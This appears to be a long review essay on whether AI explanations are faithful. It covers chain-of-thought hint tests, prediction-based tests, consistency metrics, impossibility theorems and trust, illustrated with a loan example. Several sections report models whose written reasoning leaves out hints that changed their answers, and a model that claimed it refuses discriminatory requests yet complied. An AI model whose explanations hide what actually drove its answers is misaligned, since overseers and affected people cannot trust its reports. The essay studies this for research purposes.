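The best-known tests add something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, its explanation passes only if it acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that such hints influenced models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

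In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. It gave them questions with six kinds of hint, including some hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

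Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates of 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The first figure is probably too high, because the search counts every mention of a hint as an acknowledgement.

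This rule is easy to satisfy by mentioning everything, since a text that repeats the whole question will always include the hint. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore requires an explanation to mention an inserted factor if and only if the factor changed the answer. To compute the matching metric, from Siegel and colleagues, researchers insert words into many inputs and calculate the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If a model mentions 80% of the words that changed the answer and 80% of those that did not, the correlation is 0. But the metric covers only the inserted words, so a refusal letter that named the decisive delinquency and added three invented reasons would still pass.

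*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any readable text leaves out most of a model's computation, so failing to mention a hint does not make the rest of the text false. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations failed the test. They then had the models write many explanations for each question. One model mentioned the professor's hint in at least one of 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares.

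The 90% is not very reassuring, because a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt can produce it over repeated attempts. An applicant receives only one letter, so the fuller letters the model might have written don't help them. The objection is still right that hint tests check for omissions, not false statements.

### Making the answer depend on the text

Other tests alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or replaced them with dots. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives the example of a model calculating 3!, or 1 × 2 × 3. If a tester changes the product in the reasoning to 8 and the model still answers 6, it evidently did not rely on that step. But a model that can answer from the question alone doesn't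 need the reasoning, so the test works poorly on easy questions.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* describes one version of a similar test for explanations that a model writes after its answer. The model edits its explanation just enough to support a different answer, then answers the question again with the edited explanation in view. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that different answer. This shows that the model responds to such explanations, but a persuasive, made-up explanation could also change its answer.

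Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. They compared two effects, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

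"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability is 10% at first, 40% when only the question contains the hint, and 50% when only the reasoning comes from the hinted run. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40. In the experiments with the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models, even though the researchers examined reasoning that did not mention the hint.

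So the reasoning influenced the answer, but it may still have been a bad explanation. A hint that favours B, such as the professor's remark, can lead the model to invent an argument for B, and that argument can then make B more likely. The argument would help cause the answer while hiding the hint's role. Someone who believed it would wrongly expect the model to choose B even without the remark.

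### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. They also wanted a test that would remain useful as models improve. Hints sway better models less often, so tests that rely on hints have fewer cases to examine. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

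In their test, an observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related one. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

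In the loan example, ten files differ from the refused applicant's in one or two features. The lender refuses five and approves five, so an observer who always predicts refusal is right half the time. If the explanation names the delinquency and the inquiries, and the observer predicts refusal only when a file still has both, the observer gets eight right, a gain of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the explanation instead names the history and the utilisation, the observer gets six right by the same rule, a gain of 0.2.

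The result depends on which files count as related. The lender refuses all four files with a single change. If we use only those files, the observer who always predicts refusal is always right, and either explanation would cut the observer's accuracy to 50%.

Mayne and colleagues took their related questions from real records in seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who leave their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about who should die in a road accident. They turned each record into a short description followed by a question with two possible answers. For the first six datasets, a related question came from another record that differed in at most two features. They chose 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset.

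The observers were five language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The 18 models under test came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. On average, explanations from each of the 18 improved the observers' predictions. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 34.7%, which means the explanations corrected about a third of the errors. Normalised gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

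The average gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from some models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

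An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This was true of 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and between about 6% and 9% of those from the commercial models listed. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading, since the observers might have predicted wrongly without them too. Models also answer inconsistently when someone repeats a question, so even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of only 77.8%.

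### Whose explanation is it?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
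|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than another model's, by more than chance would explain. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model with no access to the one it was explaining could still achieve about nine-tenths of the gain. The test therefore mostly rewards good guesses about the reasons behind an answer, which an outsider can also make. If faithfulness just means helping people predict a model's behavior, this isn't a flaw, and an outsider's explanation can be faithful. But if a faithful explanation has to report what happened inside the model, most of the gain isn't evidence of faithfulness.

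The gain also depends on the observer. Explanations improved prediction accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the two strongest observers and by 11 or 12 for the other three. Without explanations, all five predicted too often that a small change to the question would change the answer, and part of the gain came from correcting this error. A true explanation would produce no gain if it only confirmed what the observer already expected.

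Observers may also solve the task themselves instead of using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined a different prediction test, in which the observers are language models that predict how a classifier will label new texts. On several datasets, observers agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the most successful explanation was one that only revealed which name belonged to which label.

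Mayne's team guards against the first problem by subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells its observer to predict the other AI's behaviour and not to answer the question itself. Such instructions may not be enough on their own, since scores generally fell when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their observers to simulate the classifier.

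### Can both results be right?

The hint tests suggest that models often conceal what influenced them, while the prediction test suggests that their explanations are informative. These findings are compatible because a hint test checks whether an explanation reports one cause the tester already knows about, and the prediction test checks whether it describes how the ordinary details of a question affect the answer.

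Suppose a lender's model refuses every file that contains a certain code and otherwise follows the loan formula, and its explanations describe the formula perfectly. If none of the related files contains the code, the gain is 1, but a hint test that inserts the code gives a score of 0. A model that copied the applicant's whole file into every explanation would pass every hint test but give the observer no new information. A 25% acknowledgement rate and a 35% gain are therefore not on the same scale, and neither test has a pass mark.

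The prediction test is the better guide to how a model treats ordinary applicants. It is much weaker evidence about a cause the model might have been trained to leave out of its explanation, unless the related questions vary that cause. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to models that try to obscure their reasoning.

### Consistency and the inner process

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. A model could produce its answers and its explanations with entirely separate parameters and still give consistent outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank compare such testing to a police interrogation, which may take hours to expose a contradiction, and say that a test of faithfulness would have to be more like a lie detector.

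In one study, researchers ran eight existing tests of models' explanations on 11 models. For one version of Llama 2 on a single task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, often scored 0% or 100% because changing its input did not change its answers.

"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" proposes a measure called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. The paper does not claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness, only that it comes closer to the model's internal workings than earlier tests do. CC-SHAP can also penalise a true statement. If a model correctly writes that it ignored an applicant's postcode, the postcode contributed to the explanation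 but not to the answer, and this mismatch can lower the score.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests metrics meant to measure whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava altered what models treated as fact, so that when it came to the capital of France, one model thought it was Berlin and another thought it was London. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because it is Berlin" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good metric should score the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, which guessing would do half the time. No metric beat guessing on every task and model.

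Some of the lowest scores are misleading because yes-or-no metrics often produce the same result for both explanations, and a tie counts as a failure. In one of these metrics, a prediction test, observers had to predict the answer to the original question, which is "no" in both cases. A related question, such as whether Berlin is the capital of France, should distinguish the two models.

One reply to the objection that behavioural tests measure only consistency is that many explanations are themselves claims about behaviour. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), if a model's explanation lists certain words as important for its prediction, the model should be unable to make the same prediction without them. On this view, testing the behaviour checks whether the explanation is true. The reply works for "I would have approved the loan without the delinquency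 and the inquiries", but not for "I considered the delinquency first", which is a claim about the order of steps inside the model.

Examining a model's internal computation would not immediately settle whether its explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank admit that nobody knows how much the parameters behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal values into words at each step of its written reasoning, then train a classifier on the results to detect unfaithful reasoning. To train or check such a classifier, someone still has to decide which examples are unfaithful.

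A model can also be made consistent by changing either its description of itself or its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that wrote that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. The researchers tried both kinds of training. Training models to change their descriptions to fit their behaviour raised another model's success in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training them to change their behaviour to fit their descriptions reduced the failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

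Both kinds of training improve consistency, but the second does so by changing the model's behavior to match its description. This can make a statement about which loans the model will refuse in future true, but it cannot make a false explanation of last week's refusal accurate.

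## Can an explanation be accurate, short and stable at once?

Most of the explanation methods described so far fail at least one test of accuracy. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that this was inevitable. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will not match that reasoning on some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough can find such an input and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and thought it unproductive to keep proving that individual methods fall short.

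They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, so that a method could count as "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". One way is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might work well on film reviews but badly on question answering. Another is to grade it by region of the input.

Suppose the lender sums up its model with the rule "We refuse anyone with both a delinquency and recent inquiries." The rule matches the model's decision on 14 of the 16 possible files. It misses two files that the model refuses, which combine a short history and high utilisation with either a delinquency or recent inquiries, but not both. So the rule is always right for people with a long history or low utilisation, but right for only two of the four files that combine a short history with high utilisation. An overall grade of 88% would hide this difference.

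An explanation's overall grade, like its consistency and sufficiency, depends on who applies. Li (2026) proves in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that if a simplified account is systematically wrong in some region, a shift of the data towards that region can expose the error while the original model still performs well. If all 16 files are equally common, the lender's rule errs 12.5% of the time. If the two exceptional files made up half of a new intake and the other half resembled the old intake, the rule would err 56% of the time, even though neither it nor the model had changed.

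### The length of a completely faithful explanation

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on explanations that contain no errors. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of each of the model's possible outputs to any precision. Their theorem relates the length of such an explanation to two other quantities.

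The log-perplexity measures the model's performance. It is −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the true output y for the input x. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and a probability of about one in a thousand gives 10 bits, so lower is better. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y | x) measures how hard the task is. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Averaged over the cases that the model meets, and leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, the theorem is

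log-perplexity + length of explanation ≥ conditional Kolmogorov complexity

The reason is that someone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to compress the true output into a code whose length is about the log-perplexity. The explanation and the code together make a program that produces the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

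Suppose the outputs are images with an average complexity of 1,000,000 bits. A model with a log-perplexity of 200,000 bits needs an explanation of at least 800,000 bits, or about 25,000 words of plain text. A much worse model, with a log-perplexity of 900,000 bits, might need an explanation of only 100,000 bits, or about 3,000 words.

Suzuki and Wang add a comparison with human reading speed. A language model's source code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation of it. A small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading at a normal speed day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take 14 years.

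The theorem is weaker than this comparison suggests. A program can produce an output by containing it, so the complexity is never much greater than the length of the output. If a model answers in a paragraph, the theorem never requires much more than a paragraph of explanation. For a lender's model that outputs only "refuse" or "approve", it requires almost none. "The model refuses this applicant with certainty" is a completely faithful explanation of that one output by Suzuki and Wang's definition, because it determines the probabilities of both "refuse" and "approve".

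The theorem's requirement could be large for long outputs, but nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic task. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program could match today's large models. Their reason is that text generation worked poorly before those models existed.

Few people need complete faithfulness. An applicant wants to know why they were refused, and an account of the model's behaviour on every possible file would mostly concern other people. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and they leave limits on partly faithful explanations to later work. A lender that wants complete faithfulness can use a simple, readable model to make the decisions and accept any loss of performance.

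### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Another impossibility theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), concerns correlated features. The paper gives the example of a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio. The two are strongly correlated, so a model can predict defaults about equally well by relying mainly on either. If the lender retrains the model 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The main reason given in a refusal notice would then depend on the random seed.

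Three properties of a feature ranking are faithfulness, stability and completeness. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has higher importance in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if two possible models order a pair of features differently. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, but a ranking faithful to the second model must put the debt ratio first.

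The proof is a few lines long and assumes only that such a pair of models exists. Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Much of their other work concerns how often this happens and how large the differences are. Gradient boosting, a common method, builds decision trees one after another, and each tree corrects the earlier ones' errors. Whichever correlated feature the first tree uses takes up most of the signal the two share, leaving less for the other. In random forests, training builds the trees independently, so the importance of the two features evens out as the number of trees grows.

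Their idealised formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, gradient boosting gives the favoured one 5.3 times as much importance as the other. In their experiments, the model used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula is a rough guide at best. A survey found the instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, and the true share is probably higher because the survey had limited power to detect it.

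Their remedy is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average each feature's importance. If the difference between two averages is too small to distinguish from chance, the lender reports a tie. In tests on artificial data, the order of two correlated features changed between single models 16–19% of the time, and between averages of 25 models 3–4% of the time. Some pairs need more than 25 models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, the order still changed about 30% of the time with 25 models, though not with 50.

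### Does accuracy require stability?

Suppose the lender trains two models that differ only in how they treat an applicant with low income and a high debt ratio. The first adds 3 points for income and 1 for the debt ratio, and the second does the reverse. On average, each feature adds 2 points. This average fairly summarizes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it is false of both models because neither gives the two features equal weight.

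Caraker and colleagues distinguish explanations of one model from explanations of all the models the training procedure might produce, and they use averaging for the second kind. For someone who needs to know about a particular model, they suggest giving that model's own numbers with a warning that the order is unstable.

So stability isn't part of faithfulness as researchers usually define it. An accurate explanation of a model has to change when the model changes in the relevant way. If the lender used the first model to refuse the applicant, "mainly your income" is true even though the main reason would have been different under the second model. The applicant may fairly complain that the reason was arbitrary, but that complaint is about how the lender chose its model.

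Stability matters when people use an explanation to draw conclusions beyond the model it explains. An applicant who works for a year to raise their income may then face a retrained model that gives more weight to the debt ratio. A scientist may want to know which feature matters in the data. A ranking from one model is weak evidence for either purpose, even if it is perfectly faithful to that model.

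Such differences can also arise when features are uncorrelated. Li simulated credit scores from a known formula with four independent features. In the formula, utilisation had an average importance of 25 and delinquencies 24. Five kinds of model trained on the data all had low error, but two ranked delinquencies above utilisation.

A less specific statement can still hold for all the models. "Your income and your debt ratio together added 4 points" is true of both of the lender's models and is short enough for a letter. It remains accurate after retraining because it doesn't say which feature counted for more.

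### What an explanation rules out

Taken too far, this strategy makes an explanation uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output. It is perfectly faithful but useless. Saying that the model refuses the applicant with certainty is useless for the same reason.

To exclude such cases, they start from all the models that a reader considers possible. The output for one applicant rules out the models that would have given a different output. The explanation is informative if it also limits what the remaining models could predict for a random sample of other people. This requirement is weak, because an explanation meets it by ruling out one pattern of predictions on some of the samples. Popular methods still fail to meet it unless the reader already knows that the model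 is fairly simple.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| A rule with a stated success rate | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rate is 100% |
| A changed input that gets a different decision | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or no closer input changes the decision |

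If an explanation states that a model refuses 90% of people whose files meet a certain rule, it doesn't restrict the model's decisions on any given sample of 1,000 applicants. A deep enough decision tree can put each of those applicants in a tiny region of their own, give each one any decision, and still refuse 90% of the people who meet the rule. If the stated rate is 100%, the model must refuse everyone in the sample who meets the rule, however deep the tree is.

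The closest counterfactual is informative for a similar reason. Any file closer to the original than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as the original.

These results assume that features vary continuously, so a random sample almost never contains the exact file named in a counterfactual. In the loan example there are only 16 files, and knowing the decision for one of them rules out some models. An applicant who plans to submit that changed file also learns what they wanted to know, even if they learn nothing about anyone else. Few readers would think that a lender's model could be a tree of any depth. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with further information, such as how stable the model's decisions are. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attributions gives a similar reason to include it.

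The exceptions in the table also show that the argument that every simplification must be wrong somewhere doesn't always hold. The sufficient reason "The delinquency and the inquiries were enough for refusal" leaves out the applicant's score, but it is true of all four files it covers and implies nothing about the others. The argument does apply to a surrogate model, which has to give an output for every input. If it is too simple to match the original everywhere, some of its outputs will be wrong.

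### Idealised explanations

Nobody can yet compute exact guarantees of this kind for large neural networks, so people often rely on approximations. Fleisher defends these approximations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) against what he calls the rationalisation objection. The objection is that an explanation model such as LIME's computes a different function from the original model and sometimes makes different predictions, so it probably cannot give people much understanding of the original. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientists routinely learn from false models.

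Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. A more complicated equation is accurate over a wider range of conditions, but someone who learns the simple law still gains some understanding of gases. Fleisher gives three signs that such a falsehood is useful: it makes the model simple enough to grasp, it indicates what makes no difference to the result, and it removes some real patterns so that others are easier to see.

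The split attribution for the refused applicant, (2, 2, 3, 2.5), can serve as an idealisation if we read it as a formula:

s = 2·H + 2·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

This formula is false because it adds the effects of history and utilisation, whereas the model multiplies them. Its score is 2 points too high for the eight files with only one of those two adverse features. Yet with a cut-off of 5, it gives the right decision for all 16 files, so someone who wants to know whom the lender refuses can safely use it. It would be a bad guide for a lender that set interest rates from the score. It would also fail with a cut-off of 4.9, because it would predict refusal for two files that score 5 in the formula but only 3 in the model.

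Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that researchers therefore need to evaluate idealisations instead of accepting or rejecting them all. She contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres, but allowed nitrogen from farms to travel much further. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms and was later dropped. On one influential account, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail to meet this standard.

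People also need to know where an idealisation stops working. Physicists know when the gas law fails, but a person who receives a LIME explanation seldom knows how far from their own case it holds. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which also compares explanation methods to scientific models, warns that local approximations are "often misleading or inaccurate outside of their domain".

Idealisation does not excuse a false reason in a refusal letter. Fleisher himself says that a lender may blame an applicant's low income only if income drove the decision. People probably learn from the true part of an idealisation. The gas law is instructive because interactions between molecules make little difference at low pressure, and the false loan formula is useful because its 16 decisions are right. An idealised explanation can then be accurate in the claim that people are meant to take from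 it, but someone has to state that claim.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfect predictor cannot establish how the predicted phenomenon works. Testing the predictor compares its outputs with real outcomes, and testing the explanation compares it with the predictor, so neither test examines the process that produces the outcomes. Even if the loan formula predicted every default, economists would need other evidence to test whether a short credit history makes heavy borrowing more dangerous.

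### Deep or superficial?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* is much more critical of simplification. It describes a paradox in which "deep" explanations represent a complex model faithfully but overwhelm most people, while "superficial" ones are easy to follow but incomplete or false. Superficial explanations also make people think they understand the model. On this view, a completely faithful second model would not help either, because the original would then no longer be a black box and would need no explanation.

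Part of this dilemma comes from the definitions. A footnote describes deep explanations as technical accounts that are not inherently interpretable, and its examples of superficial explanations are simple but unfaithful charts and models. Neither category includes explanations that are both readable and true. The argument about a second model also fails, because an exact copy of a language model's parameters would be completely faithful and just as hard to read as the original.

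It is fair to charge a readable account with inaccuracy if it claims to describe the whole of a large model. The charge is much weaker against a limited claim, such as a sufficient reason or a counterfactual, which can be short and exactly true. A limited claim can still mislead through what it omits, but a second claim can supply some of what is missing. For example, a lender that names the delinquency and the inquiries as sufficient reason for a refusal can add that correcting the utilisation and the delinquency would have led to approval. Both statements are easy to read and accurate, although neither describes how the model calculates its score.

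## What would make an explanation trustworthy?

People can disbelieve a true explanation or believe a false one. When laws and standards call for trustworthy explanations, "trustworthy" could mean that an explanation deserves belief or that it helps people trust the model when they should. In the cancer example, a map that highlights the hospital's name deserves belief because the model did use the name, but a radiologist who believes the map will trust the model less.

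A trustworthy model can also come with untrustworthy explanations. Suppose a lender's model is excellent, but a separate program writes plausible reasons for the model's refusals that have nothing to do with how it works. A loan officer may come to trust the model because of these reasons, even though the officer shouldn't believe them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a state of a person, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing they trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines both in terms of a contract, which is something specific that a person expects a model to do. The contract might be that the model predicts loan defaults correctly, or that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract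 and accept the risk that it will fail.

Trust in this sense requires risk. A loan officer who relies on a credit score risks a default, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal. A volunteer who labels easy sentences in an experiment risks nothing, so asking whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the person's trust. Suppose the loan officer trusts a model because its screens look professional. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good models and good screens, so the screens are some evidence of quality. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the screens would look the same and the officer would trust it as much as before. The officer's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails.

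This standard is strict, since the officer may be reasonable to treat good design as a clue. But the clue stops working once companies learn they can win trust by spending only on the screens. A well-written explanation could become the same kind of clue.

### How an explanation could supply warrant

A person's trust in a model can be warranted by how the model behaves, for example in tests. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call this extrinsic trust and compare it to trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust is only as good as the tests, which have to resemble the cases the person will rely on the model for. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, like trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies.

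Explanations are meant to make intrinsic trust possible. This trust requires a person to understand the model's "true reasoning process" and that process to match what they already consider good reasoning. For example, someone who thinks commas are irrelevant to whether a text is true can gain some intrinsic trust in a fact-checking model by learning that it ignores them. But even the simplest decision tree for judging credit gives no intrinsic trust to a person who has no idea how lenders should judge it.

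An explanation can also make a poor model useful. Suppose a model is right about 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 10% of those with short ones. If the groups are equally large, it is right only half the time. But an officer who learns this pattern from an explanation can rely on the model for people with long histories. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, rather than on its overall performance.

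However, this account cannot replace a criterion of accuracy because it relies on the "true reasoning process", which researchers have been unable to define. The test of warrant has the same problem. Suppose an officer trusts a model to ignore postcodes because an attribution method gives the postcode a score of 0. This trust is warranted only if the method would have given a different score had the model used postcodes. A method that always gives postcodes a 0 cannot warrant trust, however convincing its output looks.

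On this account, stating the contract narrows what the explanation has to get right. If the contract concerns only postcodes, the explanation has to be accurate about postcodes, and it doesn't matter whether the credit history gets 2 points or 4. But the contract has to be worded exactly, because "treats applicants fairly" has several formal versions, and no model can satisfy all of them.

### Consistency as evidence of accuracy

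Even if nobody can compare explanations with a model's true reasoning, they can compare explanations with each other. *How can we trust opaque systems?* builds two requirements on this idea. "Explanation method robustness" requires a single method to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. If X is the method, and z₁ and z₂ are two cases, each made up of an input and its output, then

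distance(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ distance(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

distance(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ distance(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

"Explanatory robustness" requires different methods with the same goal to agree. For another method Y,

distance(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε

where φ converts Y's explanations into the same form as X's, for example from Shapley values into a heat map. The methods must also give different explanations when the cases are clearly different. Each method has to pass the test of its own consistency before anyone compares it with others.

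The reason for requiring agreement comes from the experimental sciences. Methods prone to different errors are unlikely to reach the same wrong result by chance. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Requiring different explanations for different cases guards against methods that agree because their results don't depend on the model. In one experiment, most kinds of saliency map looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random parameters, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned, even though they were consistent.

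The paper treats its conditions as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness, because methods can agree and all be wrong. Suppose we reverse the sign of every number an attribution method produces, so that the refused applicant's (2, 2, 3, 2.5) becomes (−2, −2, −3, −2.5). The applicant would now read that the delinquency helped. Yet reversing the signs does not change the distances between explanations on any ordinary measure, so the reversed method passes the consistency test whenever the original does. Two reversed methods also agree with each other exactly as well as the originals did.

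Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when they share assumptions. If they all compare the refused applicant with an approved one who also has a short credit history, they will all give credit history a score of 0.

The conditions may not even be necessary. The split and one-at-a-time attributions each correctly report the quantity they measure, but they differ by 2 points on both history and utilisation, so they disagree unless the tolerance is generous. They arguably need not agree, because they have different goals, but then someone has to state the goal before running the test. The paper also leaves the distances and tolerances to context, so someone has to choose those too, and two auditors who chose differently could reach opposite verdicts.

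The paper reports no new experiments and leaves open how strongly passing the tests correlates with being correct. For now, the conditions are more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. For example, a method that gives the same maps for trained and untrained networks is a poor guide to what a network has learned, whatever tolerance an auditor chooses.

### What people trust in experiments

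An empty reason can persuade people as well as a real one. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

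*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as one saying the recommended meal was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The third read that the app had calculated calories and nutritional values from the mother's details.

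Two of the ten people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine who saw placebo explanations and all ten who saw detailed ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were small, everyone had a background in IT, and little was at stake, so the team described the results without testing them statistically.

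The app was also a mock-up, and the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place. The experiment therefore compared empty text with detailed text, not false explanations with true ones. None of the trust was warranted in the sense above, because there was no working algorithm to cause it.

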